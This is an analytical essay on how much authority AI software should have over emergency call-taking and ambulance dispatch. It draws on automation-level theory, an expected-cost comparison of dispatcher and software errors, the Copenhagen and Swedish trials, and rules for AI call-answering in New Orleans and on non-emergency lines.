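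Shneiderman is right that a whole system can combine high automation with high human control. Dispatch software, for example, can recalculate every ambulance's travel time each second and still let the dispatcher send any of them. But in a single decision, more control for the software can mean less for the dispatcher. If they select different ambulances, only one selection can be final, and Shneiderman's two axes don't show which. The ten levels are more useful for describing who has authority over that decision.

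Shneiderman also rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which EASA uses to define Level 2B. At that level, the AI and the user share goals and divide up tasks as they go, like a pilot and a "virtual co-pilot". Shneiderman worries about who is responsible in such a team. In a call centre, for example, an address can go unchecked if the call-taker relies on the program to check it and the program is set up to leave that to the call-taker.

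Another objection is that designers often choose what to automate using lists that can go out of date. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what humans and machines each do better, and designers have used such lists ever since. On Fitts's list, humans are better at perceiving patterns of sound and at storing very large amounts of information for long periods. Machines now do both well enough that a centre could use the list to justify keeping people on tasks they no longer do better.

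Updating the list would not solve the problem. Inagaki cites critics who found it too general and lacking in numbers. He also cites Sheridan's point that a fair comparison needs data for the particular setting, which mostly do not exist. People also get tired, so a comparison that holds at the start of a shift may not hold at the end. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, object that such lists treat tasks as interchangeable parts, even though giving one to a machine changes the remaining work. A call-taker with live transcription no longer types everything but has to listen and check the text at the same time, which may be harder.

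Parasuraman and colleagues accept that automation changes people's work, so their procedure begins with the effects on people. Sheridan wanted to keep one idea from the list, that people and machines complement each other, and to stop treating them as competitors. For a call centre, this means testing the call-taker and the software together, since they will answer calls together.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a more basic criticism in a 2012 report that Shneiderman quotes, calling levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. When a scale has full automation at the top, developers can end up treating it as a plan and expecting each new version to reach the next level. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The board's criticism is a good reason not to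 write "level 7 by next year" into a contract, but it does not rule out using the levels to record what a system may do today.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, agree with an earlier critic that models built on stages of human thought may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research on the problems that designers of real control rooms face. If they are right, knowing that a tool works at level 6 won't help a centre much in predicting whether its dispatchers will notice a bad choice, though the centre will still know that the software will act if they don't.

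### Matching authority, ability and responsibility

The levels describe what the machine may do, but not whether the person working with it can do what the design expects, or who is responsible for the result. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study cars that share control with their drivers, argue that authority, ability and responsibility should match. Ability means having the knowledge, time and tools to do something. People should not be held responsible for more than they have the authority to change, and authority is of little use without the ability to exercise it.

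The FAA's design standard similarly requires designers to keep the user in command, partly because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and partly because automation can fail. It also advises against automation that blocks a user's action and can't be overridden, except when the user doesn't have enough time to decide.

Under this exception, the machine makes the final decision because a person would be too slow, so that person cannot reasonably be held responsible for it. Responsibility should pass to whoever gave the machine its authority, such as the manager who approved the setting or the supplier that wrote the rule.

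EASA's Issue 02 has the same difficulty at Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority but "consistently remains accountable for the operations". EASA says only that it will have to reexamine accountability at Level 3, where systems have full authority. But the question already arises at Level 2B if the AI can make a decision that the user has no realistic chance to reverse. EASA writes in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

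The mismatch tends to be worst in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge (1983) described the classic approach to automation as leaving the operator responsible for these conditions. The operator then has to take over at the hardest moment, often with little recent practice.

A person held responsible for something they cannot control has few good options. A dispatcher who expects blame for every wrong ambulance may veto anything unusual, including correct choices, or may approve everything and blame the software afterwards. Call-takers may keep private notes to show that a delay was not their fault, which leaves less time for callers. The centre may also fix the wrong problem after an accident. If a dispatcher misses a ten-second window for a veto while talking to another caller, retraining that dispatcher will not prevent the next one from missing it in the same situation.

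Trouble also arises when people are able to make a decision but lack the authority. An ambulance crew may recognise that an address does not exist, but if only the dispatch software can change the destination, they have to persuade someone at the centre before going elsewhere. Letting the crew correct the address and report the change would give the authority to the people who know the address is wrong.

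Inagaki warns that when designers automate everything they can, or whatever is cheapest, operators may not know which tasks are theirs and which are the machine's. Call centres that buy AI because they are short of staff are especially at risk, since they want to take tasks away from people. A centre can avoid the confusion by specifying, for each stage of a call, who can stop the software, how long they have to do it and who is responsible for the outcome. For the ten-second veto, the centre would either give a dispatcher time to watch for it or hold the manager who chose ten seconds responsible for the ambulances that nobody had time to stop.

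## Deciding who should have the last word

When a dispatcher and the software disagree about a call, the centre needs to know which one to follow. It can decide this in advance by comparing how often each is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Comparing the cost of mistakes

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a test for choosing between a person and a machine in detection tasks, such as noticing that an engine has failed or that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. The better decider is the one whose mistakes do less harm on average.

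For cardiac arrest, let π be the share of calls that involve one. The dispatcher misses a fraction mH of the arrests and raises a false alarm on a fraction fH of the other calls. The machine's rates are mA and fA. CM is the extra harm done by missing an arrest instead of recognising it, and CF is the extra harm done by a false alarm instead of a correct dismissal. If the dispatcher decides alone, the average cost per call is:

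π mH CM + (1 − π) fH CF

The machine's cost has the same form, with mA and fA. The machine is the better sole decider if its cost is lower, which rearranges to:

π(mH − mA)CM > (1 − π)(fA − fH)CF

The left side is the harm avoided by missing fewer arrests, and the right side is the harm added by more false alarms. A machine that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds is better whatever the costs. More often it misses less and raises more false alarms, and then the choice depends on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The machine should decide if CM/CF is above this break-even value:

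(1 − π)(fA − fH) / π(mH − mA)

To use the break-even value, the centre only has to judge whether a miss is more or less than, say, 40 times as bad as a false alarm. It doesn't need to put a price on a life. The break-even value is higher for rarer conditions, because more of the calls are ordinary ones that could set off a false alarm.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) provides the figures needed for this test. It reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's ambulance service from September 2018 to December 2019. Software monitored emergency calls and, every second, estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far. When the estimate passed a set threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

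The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in handling emergency calls. They could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

The trial randomised 5,242 calls. The researchers excluded 4,283 that were not arrests and 305 others, such as repeat calls and calls where someone had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not (P = .15). They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of the calls with an alert and 61.9% of those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

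The software was right about all 654 of these patients, since the trial included only cardiac arrests it had flagged. But dispatchers had the last word, and most of the software's advantage was lost. Those who saw the alert missed 22 arrests, and when they did recognise one, following the alert would have saved about 20 seconds on average.

The dispatchers' caution is understandable. In the group that saw the alerts, about 82% of them were false, and the tool gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out. Dispatchers had to weigh each alert against a conversation they had heard themselves.

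Alerts may still be useful despite the trial's result. Its planners chose a sample size that could detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

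The research did not compare how many patients survived. The software also never sent an ambulance by itself, so any figure for what would happen if it did is calculated rather than observed.

### Applying the test to Copenhagen

The software processed 169,049 calls during the trial period, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests. This larger set includes the arrests that the software failed to flag, so both sides score lower on it than in the trial:

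| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Arrests missed (m) | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| Other calls correctly dismissed (specificity) | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| False alarms among other calls (f) | 0.4% | 2.6% |

There were 167,939 calls without an arrest, or about 151 for every arrest. The break-even value is therefore:

151.3 × (0.026 − 0.004) / (0.225 − 0.150) = 44

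The software would have recognised about 83 more arrests than the dispatchers but raised nearly 3,700 more false alarms. Letting the software decide alone would be better than leaving the decision to dispatchers alone if a missed arrest does more than about 44 times as much harm as a false response. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from 42 to 47. If arrests were half as common and the error rates stayed the same, the threshold would be about 89.

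Missing an arrest can be fatal, but recognising one saves only some patients. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), letting the software decide would mean almost 900 extra false responses for each life saved. Whether that is acceptable depends on how busy the ambulances are, so the answer could change during the day. A false response wastes fuel and a crew's time, and at busy times it may also delay help for someone else who is dying.

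### Letting either one send help

A dispatch centre can send the full response whenever either the dispatcher or the software suspects a cardiac arrest, so neither has to be the sole decider. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised.

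The figure of 28 looks better than the 44 false alarms per arrest when the software decides alone, although the two figures count slightly different things. Only 1,519 of the 4,283 false alerts would have added an ambulance, apparently because most of the other patients were getting an emergency response anyway. The full response also includes a vehicle with a physician, which the 28 excludes. A city with many ambulances and few physicians would need to count the physician vehicles separately.

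The 54 arrests, out of 654 in the trial, are the 22 that dispatchers missed with an alert and the 32 they missed without one. Among all 1,110 arrests, the software alone recognised about 83 more than the dispatchers did, so a rule that accepts either judgment would have added at least that many. This would lower the number of ambulances sent for each additional arrest recognised to about 18. But in some of those extra cases someone had already started CPR and an alert would have changed little, so 28 is the safer figure for planning.

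The rule works best when the dispatcher and the software miss different calls. In Copenhagen they seem to have missed many of the same ones. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of them. Dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of arrests overall, so they must have done much worse on the arrests the software did not flag. A later analysis found that the software often missed arrests when callers described misleading symptoms, said the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. Dispatchers probably find these calls hard too.

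Sometimes an alert is so reliable that a person has no good reason to reject it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an example from a plant where an alert indicates to the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. If the operator agrees with the alert, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99997. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040, so the expected cost is about 750 shekels for inspecting and about 0.15 for following the alert. Even an operator who suspects a false alert does best to follow it, so the paper's measure of the operator's responsibility for the outcome is zero.

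Copenhagen's dispatchers were in a very different position, because only about 18% of the alerts were right. But if such software became so accurate that dispatchers should always follow it, giving them the final decision would mostly mean that they got blamed when something went wrong.

### Trials since Copenhagen

Hardly anyone has repeated the experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish one that Spangler, Morelli and colleagues published in March 2026 as *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*.

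The Swedish trial covered patients who needed an ambulance, but not urgently, at times when too few ambulances were available. When one became free, the dispatcher marked the waiting patients for comparison. In a random half of these situations, the screen then showed which patient the software rated most at risk. The dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and chose whom to help first. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen patient had the worst vital signs or tied for the worst.

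Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the software's advice and in 62.5% of 585 without it (P = .047). Picking at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The typical wait between the comparison and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it.

The dispatchers had the last word here too, and they followed the software in 80.9% of the situations. If they had always followed it, 72.2% of the choices would have been correct. They overrode the advice about 126 times. Some of these overrides must have been right, but more were wrong, and the net result was about 26 fewer correct choices.

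The software also showed how confident it was. Its first choice was correct in 78.5% of the situations where it was confident and 67.4% of the others, yet dispatchers followed it about equally often in both. Spangler and colleagues calculated that letting the software decide when it was confident and the dispatchers decide otherwise would give the correct choice 71.8% of the time, almost as often as always following the software. A centre could therefore let its staff make the roughly half of these decisions where the software was not confident, with almost no loss of accuracy.

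This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to fit into a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have repeated comparisons to see the advice. The method for filling in missing vital signs involves chance, and rerunning it could change whether the main result is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high for this trial and as "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

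Studies on past calls don't always favour the software. In a study by Wang and colleagues, described by Lee and colleagues, a model that sorted calls by urgency was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The model rated 31.1% of calls too urgent and 8.1% not urgent enough, while the specialists rated 45.7% too urgent and 6.7% not urgent enough. Per 100 calls, the model therefore overrated 14.6 fewer and underrated 1.4 more. By the expected-value test, the specialists should have the last word if underrating a call does more than about 10 times as much harm as overrating one. A centre that considers underrating 20 times as bad should therefore keep the specialists, even though the model is more accurate overall.

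### Changing the decider as time runs out

The person and the machine are rarely equally fast in an emergency, and the test so far does not account for this. Inagaki has analysed a case where the difference in speed changes who should have the last word.

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilots must either stop or take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. They should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and continue if it has reached that speed. They have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to slow down. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the alert itself may be false.

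Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert, allowing for false alerts, misunderstanding and hesitation. Far below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is still room to stop after a moment's thought. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, because another second's delay may leave too little runway to stop. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

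A simplified call-centre example, with invented numbers, shows how this would work. Suppose that a dispatcher who spends 20 seconds asking questions gets 5% of decisions wrong, and software that decides at once gets 15% wrong. Over 100 calls, the dispatcher makes 10 fewer mistakes but adds 2,000 seconds of waiting, or 200 seconds for each mistake avoided. The dispatcher should therefore have the last word when one mistake does more harm than 200 seconds of delay. For a caller with a broken wrist, it almost certainly does. For someone who has stopped breathing, 200 seconds without help is far worse than an unnecessary ambulance, so the software should act first.

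Somebody also has to decide when authority changes hands. The operator could do this, but Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's objection that people who have time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. Experiments have had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to switch on the automation. In others, letting people choose worked less well when their workload rose suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. A dispatcher at the end of a night shift during a storm is both tired and facing a sudden rise in workload. A written trigger, such as a set number of callers waiting, would not depend on the dispatcher noticing that they need help.

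### The case for human final authority

The opposing view is that a person must always have the final say, including over when a machine takes control. Charles Billings and David Woods argued for this principle, known as human-centred automation, in aviation. After much debate, a committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about air traffic control. It said machines could do most of the information gathering and analysis, but controllers should make the decisions, with some help from decision aids. Lee and colleagues also want dispatchers to keep final authority.

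One reason is that the computer can fail or work from bad data. If it can take control whenever it calculates that it should, the operator has to watch for wrong takeovers while doing the original job. Another reason is that software only follows the rules or patterns its designers gave it, and emergencies are often unusual. The error rates in the expected-value test describe past calls, so they may be a poor guide to a chemical leak that produces a hundred callers with symptoms nobody has heard before. A person is more likely to notice that something new is happening.

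Accident reports don't settle whether people or automation should have the last word. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, note that both switching automation off in an emergency and leaving it on have led to disaster. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine near California, and the autopilot countered the resulting roll until it reached its limit. The aircraft fell out of control until the pilot switched to manual and recovered at 9,500 feet. In 1994 the autopilot of an ATR-72 near Chicago compensated for ice on the wings until it reached its limit, then switched itself off, as its designers had intended. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not recover it.

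A pilot saved the first aircraft by taking control, but the crew of the second received control too late to use it.

Designers can try to help people use final authority in time. Inagaki found that pilots could keep authority throughout the take-off only if the cockpit display changed. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should stop before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. A display that shows "go" or "abort" removes that step. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

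A call centre could make the same change by replacing the message "probable cardiac arrest" with "send full response now". Copenhagen's experience suggests the centre should also test whether dispatchers act on the new message.

### Letting AI raise urgency but not lower it

Many designs divide the decision, letting software raise a call's urgency by itself but leaving any lowering to a person. Knogin, which sells software for sorting emergency calls, describes a version of this in its product information. Its program looks for words that suggest a minor problem, such as "pothole", and phrases that suggest a prank, such as "just kidding", but any emergency keyword overrides them.

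The consequences of the two mistakes explain the difference. If the software wrongly raises a call's priority, a crew makes an unnecessary trip, which a dispatcher can cut short, but if it wrongly lowers the priority, a patient waits without help. The centre is also less likely to find out about the second mistake, because a crew that arrives at a false alarm reports it, while a mistake that leaves a patient unvisited may never be recorded.

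If software can only add responses, even bad software cannot prevent a response to a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher recognises, though it can send ambulances where they aren't needed. This holds only if dispatchers keep listening as carefully as they did before and there are enough ambulances for the extra responses.

People also seem more willing to accept this kind of help. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares two driving cases. In the first, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A warning prevents a crash only if the computer detects the danger, it also detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.80 for these steps, the warning works 74% of the time. Automatic braking doesn't need the third step and works 93% of the time. But a false alarm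 would brake the car in safe traffic, where another car may hit it from behind.

In the second case, the driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car, and the computer can either warn the driver or block the steering. Blocking prevents more crashes, for the same reason. But in simulator experiments, drivers accepted automatic braking and did not fully accept blocked steering, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Dispatchers might tolerate software that sends an ambulance they had overlooked, but resent software that cancels one they had sent.

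Good results from using software to raise the urgency of calls can make it look safe to use the software to lower urgency too. In Copenhagen, the software did not flag about 163,700 of the calls it processed, and only about 167 of those were cardiac arrests. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the software is right 99.9% of the time when it gives no alert. But those 167 calls were 15% of all the arrests, and many of the other unflagged callers will have needed an ambulance for something else. The 99.9% figure is therefore almost no evidence that a centre can safely downgrade calls because they have no alert.

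Seattle may have used software in the other direction, to steer callers away from ambulances. Its fire department's undisclosed AI came from Corti. The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026) reports that Corti's software detected cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers in Danish research, but with more false positives. The OECD's incident database entry *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) links the system to callers being sent to a nurse line instead of getting an ambulance, to delayed responses and to a wrongful death lawsuit. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so these are allegations at most. It is also unclear whether the software or a person chose the nurse line in any given call. But detecting cardiac arrests faster in Denmark would not be evidence that the same software can safely pick out callers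 who don't need an ambulance.

The rule is harder to apply when patients are waiting in a queue, because moving one up moves another down. The Swedish trial limited the harm by letting the software compare only patients whom a nurse had already judged less urgent, so it could make someone with a mild fever wait longer but could not put them ahead of someone in cardiac arrest. The centres also usually kept an ambulance in reserve for urgent calls.

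False alarms from different detectors also add up. One detector in Copenhagen would have increased emergency ambulance trips by 2.7%, so ten similar detectors for different conditions would increase them by about 27% if their false alarms did not overlap. Each detector might pass the expected-value test on its own, but each also leaves fewer ambulances free, which makes the next false alarm more harmful. A centre should therefore limit the total number of extra responses and test each new detector against what remains of that limit.

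Somebody must also be able to cancel a response that the software has triggered by mistake. If dispatchers can cancel one as easily as they dismissed the alerts in Copenhagen, the centre will probably get the same result. It is better to send the ambulance at once and let the dispatcher cancel it only after asking the caller whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. The dispatcher then still has the last word, without delaying the ambulance.

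## Letting AI answer or sort live emergency calls

The software in Copenhagen and Sweden advised staff after a caller had reached them. In New Orleans, software talks directly to some 911 callers, and some of them hang up without speaking to a person. A centre that allows this needs written conditions for which calls the software may take, and it needs to know which calls will meet those conditions by mistake.

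### The New Orleans rule

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) answers 911 calls in New Orleans. Its director, Karl Fasold, told the radio company Audacy that each car crash brings 20 or more calls (Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*). According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the centre has screened such calls with an AI tool since autumn 2023. Once someone has reported a crash and the centre has notified responders, the tool takes a call only if:

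- all call-takers are busy, and
- the call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

The software greets callers on behalf of New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. The software tells callers who say "yes" that the centre knows about the crash, and asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or know something more. Otherwise, it says, they may hang up. The centre logs and records the call either way.

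This default-to-human rule sends every call to a person unless the call meets all the stated conditions. Its main advantage is that nobody has to foresee every kind of emergency. If a caller reports a fire, says nothing or has a phone that sends no location, the call fails one of the conditions and goes to a person.

Press accounts disagree about how the tool works. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers*, described AI answering the city's emergency calls, but the newspaper later corrected the story. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* says anyone calling from within 200 metres of a crash goes straight to the AI, without mentioning whether call-takers must be busy first. Under that rule, the AI would answer these calls even when a person was free to take them. OPCD's account is the best guide to the current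 rule, although the agency wrote it to defend itself.

### What each condition lets through

The tool runs only when all call-takers are busy, so its callers would otherwise be on hold. They lose little by answering a question, as long as they keep their place in the queue. OPCD says callers return to the queue but doesn't say whether they keep their place. A centre writing its own rule should guarantee that they do, and should let a call-taker who becomes free interrupt the tool.

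How often all call-takers are busy depends on staffing. Suppose 100 calls an hour arrive at random, each takes three minutes and nobody gives up waiting. With ten call-takers, the standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives a 4% chance that a new caller finds them all busy. With six, the chance is 59%. Fasold estimates that his agency has a similar staffing shortfall, about 40%. A centre could therefore end up using its AI about 16 times as often under the same rule.

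Everyone within a circle of 12.6 hectares meets the distance condition, including people who don't know there has been a crash. Someone reporting a heart attack in a flat above the road meets it, and only the question distinguishes them from the witnesses. Location errors add more such callers. A position accurate enough for the FCC's routing rule can still be 165 metres out, so a caller 300 metres from the crash could appear to be inside the circle. The opposite error does no harm, because a person answers when a witness appears to be outside. A centre can therefore shrink the circle, or require a more precise location, and lose only some of the time it hoped to save.

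A second crash is harder to catch because callers may say "yes" in good faith. If traffic backs up behind the first crash and someone runs into the last car, a passing driver may assume that the wreck they see is the one the centre knows about. A former helicopter paramedic described a similar mix-up in Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026). Dispatchers first assumed that a report of a badly injured person was a repeat of a nearby case, but someone asked why anybody would report it 20 minutes later, with helicopters already circling, and it turned out to be a different crash.

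The paramedic thinks AI would miss that clue. The New Orleans question would not detect it, but a simple timer would. The tool could stop taking calls about a crash ten minutes after the first report. This would also help when crews have cleared a crash but nobody has closed the record.

The rule protects callers who cannot speak freely if they whisper something else, stay silent or pretend to order a pizza (a known way of reporting domestic violence), because none of these is a "yes". But a caller with an attacker listening may say "yes" because it sounds harmless. The software would then tell the caller they may hang up, whereas a call-taker could continue with questions that need only a yes or no.

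Frightened callers also say "yes" before they have understood the question, or say "yes, and my husband isn't breathing". The software should accept "yes" only when it is the whole answer. A centre could also reverse the question and ask, "Do you need help, or have anything to report besides the crash at this address?" A confused "yes" would then connect the caller to a person, and only a clear "no" would play the message about hanging up.

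The last safeguard is that the caller, not the software, ends the call. But this relies on callers to judge whether they know anything new. A caller who sees a child trapped in the back seat may assume the crew already knows, even if the first caller reported only a dented bumper. It would be clearer to ask callers to stay on the line if anyone is hurt or trapped, or if they see fire or smoke.

### How many callers the rule might lose

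Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports that the tool screened more than 3,500 events in 90 days and cut redundant calls among them by over 30%. If each event is one call, roughly 1,050 callers hung up without speaking to a person and about 2,450 went on to speak to one.

Suppose that 1% of the 3,500 calls concerned a separate emergency and that 5% of those callers said "yes" and hung up:

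3,500 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1.75

The centre would lose about two callers in three months, or seven a year. Some would ring again, and other people might report the same emergency. Both percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If they were 0.2% and 2%, the centre would lose one caller in 21 months. If they were 3% and 10%, it would lose more than ten in three months.

Recordings won't reveal many of these mistakes, because a caller whose emergency was missed may have said only "yes". OPCD says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool but gives no error rate. An auditor could learn more by checking whether a new emergency was discovered near the crash soon after each of these calls.

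The benefit is also uncertain. In Carbyne's example, the tool handles six of 20 calls about a crash and saves up to 16 minutes, or 2.7 minutes a call. At that rate, 1,050 calls would save about half an hour a day. Fasold told GovTech that the agency saves at least two hours a day. Use may have grown since Carbyne's count, or the larger figure may include callers who reached a call-taker anyway.

An unusual case arose under the rule on 1 January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. GovTech reports that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. A call-taker who heard that a truck had hit people and driven on might have chosen the same category.

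It is harder to explain why the AI answered at all. Under the published rule, the first calls about the attack could reach it only if someone had already reported another crash within 200 metres and every call-taker was busy. Both conditions may have been met in the early hours of New Year's Day, but the rule may also have been different then, or the report may be imprecise. A centre should log which conditions each call met, so that it can later explain why the AI answered.

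Sorting callers by distance without also asking them a question would be much more dangerous. NTIA describes software that responds to a large building collapse by finding the area with the most calls and sending callers from that area to a recording with safety and evacuation instructions. Callers from elsewhere get a person. Anyone who called while trapped in the building would get the recording, and NTIA does not mention a way for them to reach a call-taker afterwards.

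### Non-emergency lines

AI does much more of the talking on non-emergency lines, where the software usually keeps the call unless it detects an emergency. In Clark County, Washington, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*, if a caller describes an emergency, the software passes the call to a call-taker along with the details it has gathered, so the caller does not have to start again.

Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin* reports that a similar assistant, made by Aurelian, listens for "hot words" such as "injuries", "weapons" and "crash". A caller who says a relative has "got the sugar", the paramedic's example of how people describe a diabetic emergency, uses none of these words. The assistant may well understand more than these words, but it has to recognise every kind of emergency, while the New Orleans tool only has to recognise "yes".

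Fasold defends the looser rule in Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, saying that an AI mistake on the non-emergency side is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is true of most calls, and 911 remains available, but some people ring the non-emergency line with an emergency. The centre for Salt Lake County, Utah, receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. If one in 500 were an emergency and the software transferred 98% of those, it would fail to transfer 24 emergencies a year.

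Before the planned launch on 4 December 2026, Salt Lake's director said the centre had made the transfer setting "very sensitive". This is sensible, because a needless transfer only gives a call-taker a call they would have answered without the AI.

Callers can also protect themselves if they can easily leave the software. Fairfax County, Virginia, let callers ask for a person at any time during a one-day test on its non-emergency line in August 2025. Arlington's callers can opt out at several points, as Kane describes.

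Independent figures on missed emergencies are lacking. Operators mostly report how many calls the software takes. Aurelian's assistant has taken more than 50,000 calls in two Wisconsin counties and, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, more than 35,000 in Lake County, Indiana. In FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, Florida officials say the software has resolved 98.5% of non-emergency reports. That figure could include emergencies that the software mistook for routine reports.

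CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes one outside test, by journalists. They called the non-emergency line about chest pain, and the software transferred them to a dispatcher and told them they could also hang up and dial 911. That was the right response, but it is weak evidence because software that missed half of all emergencies would pass a single test half the time, and chest pain is among the easiest emergencies to recognise.

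### Ranking the queue

In some systems, a person still answers every call, but software changes the order. The software on San Diego's non-emergency line asks callers what they want and may move them up the queue, according to Government Technology. Even when a person handles the call, a long enough delay can do as much harm as a wrong answer.

Suppose urgent calls fill 60% of the call-takers' time and other calls 30%. Suppose also that both kinds of call take equally long on average, and that callers wait an average of 40 seconds when the centre answers them in order of arrival. If the centre always answers urgent calls first, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 seconds for urgent callers and 100 seconds for the rest. The average across all callers is still 40 seconds.

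Ranking gets an urgent caller answered 30 seconds sooner if the software recognises the urgency, but 60 seconds later if it mistakes the call for a routine one. If the software misjudges more than about a third of urgent calls, ranking makes urgent callers wait longer on average. The longer waits fall on people whose emergencies are hardest to recognise, such as those with unusual symptoms or a strong accent. A centre can limit the harm by placing callers near the top of the queue whenever the software does not understand them. It also needs a maximum wait, after which a caller moves to the front whatever their rank. Otherwise people at the bottom could wait for as long as higher-ranked calls kept arriving.

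Neither of the two randomised trials in Lee, Kim and Chang's review tested software that ranks callers before anyone has spoken to them. The closest evidence comes from the Swedish trial of ambulance queues reported by Spangler and colleagues. Patients whom dispatchers put first typically waited 29 minutes for an ambulance when dispatchers had the software's advice and 32 minutes when they did not. The median wait across all patients, including those passed over, was 45 minutes in both groups. The trial's monitoring committee found no safety incidents.

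That software used 2,367 variables, mostly from answers and notes that nurses had recorded, so it had far more information than a program that asks a caller one question. Dispatchers left out cases where a medical ranking could mislead, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. They did not compare patients who had called more than 30 minutes apart, so the trial gives no direct evidence about someone who has waited an hour while newer patients keep ranking higher.

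### Whether AI should answer when nobody else can

The case for AI answering is clearest when a call centre cannot keep up with demand. Victoria's Inspector-General for Emergency Management (IGEM) reviewed the Australian state's emergency lines after record demand in late 2021. The target was to answer within five seconds, but callers sometimes waited more than ten minutes. *Finding into the death of Nick Panagiotopoulos following Inquest* (Fitzgerald, 2026) is a coroner's investigation of a death involving cardiac arrest and Victoria's emergency call-taking during the pandemic.

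Callers on hold cannot tell anyone that a patient has stopped breathing. Software that only asked callers what was wrong and moved the worst cases forward could save some of these patients. Hiring enough call-takers would be better, but it will not help people who are on hold now.

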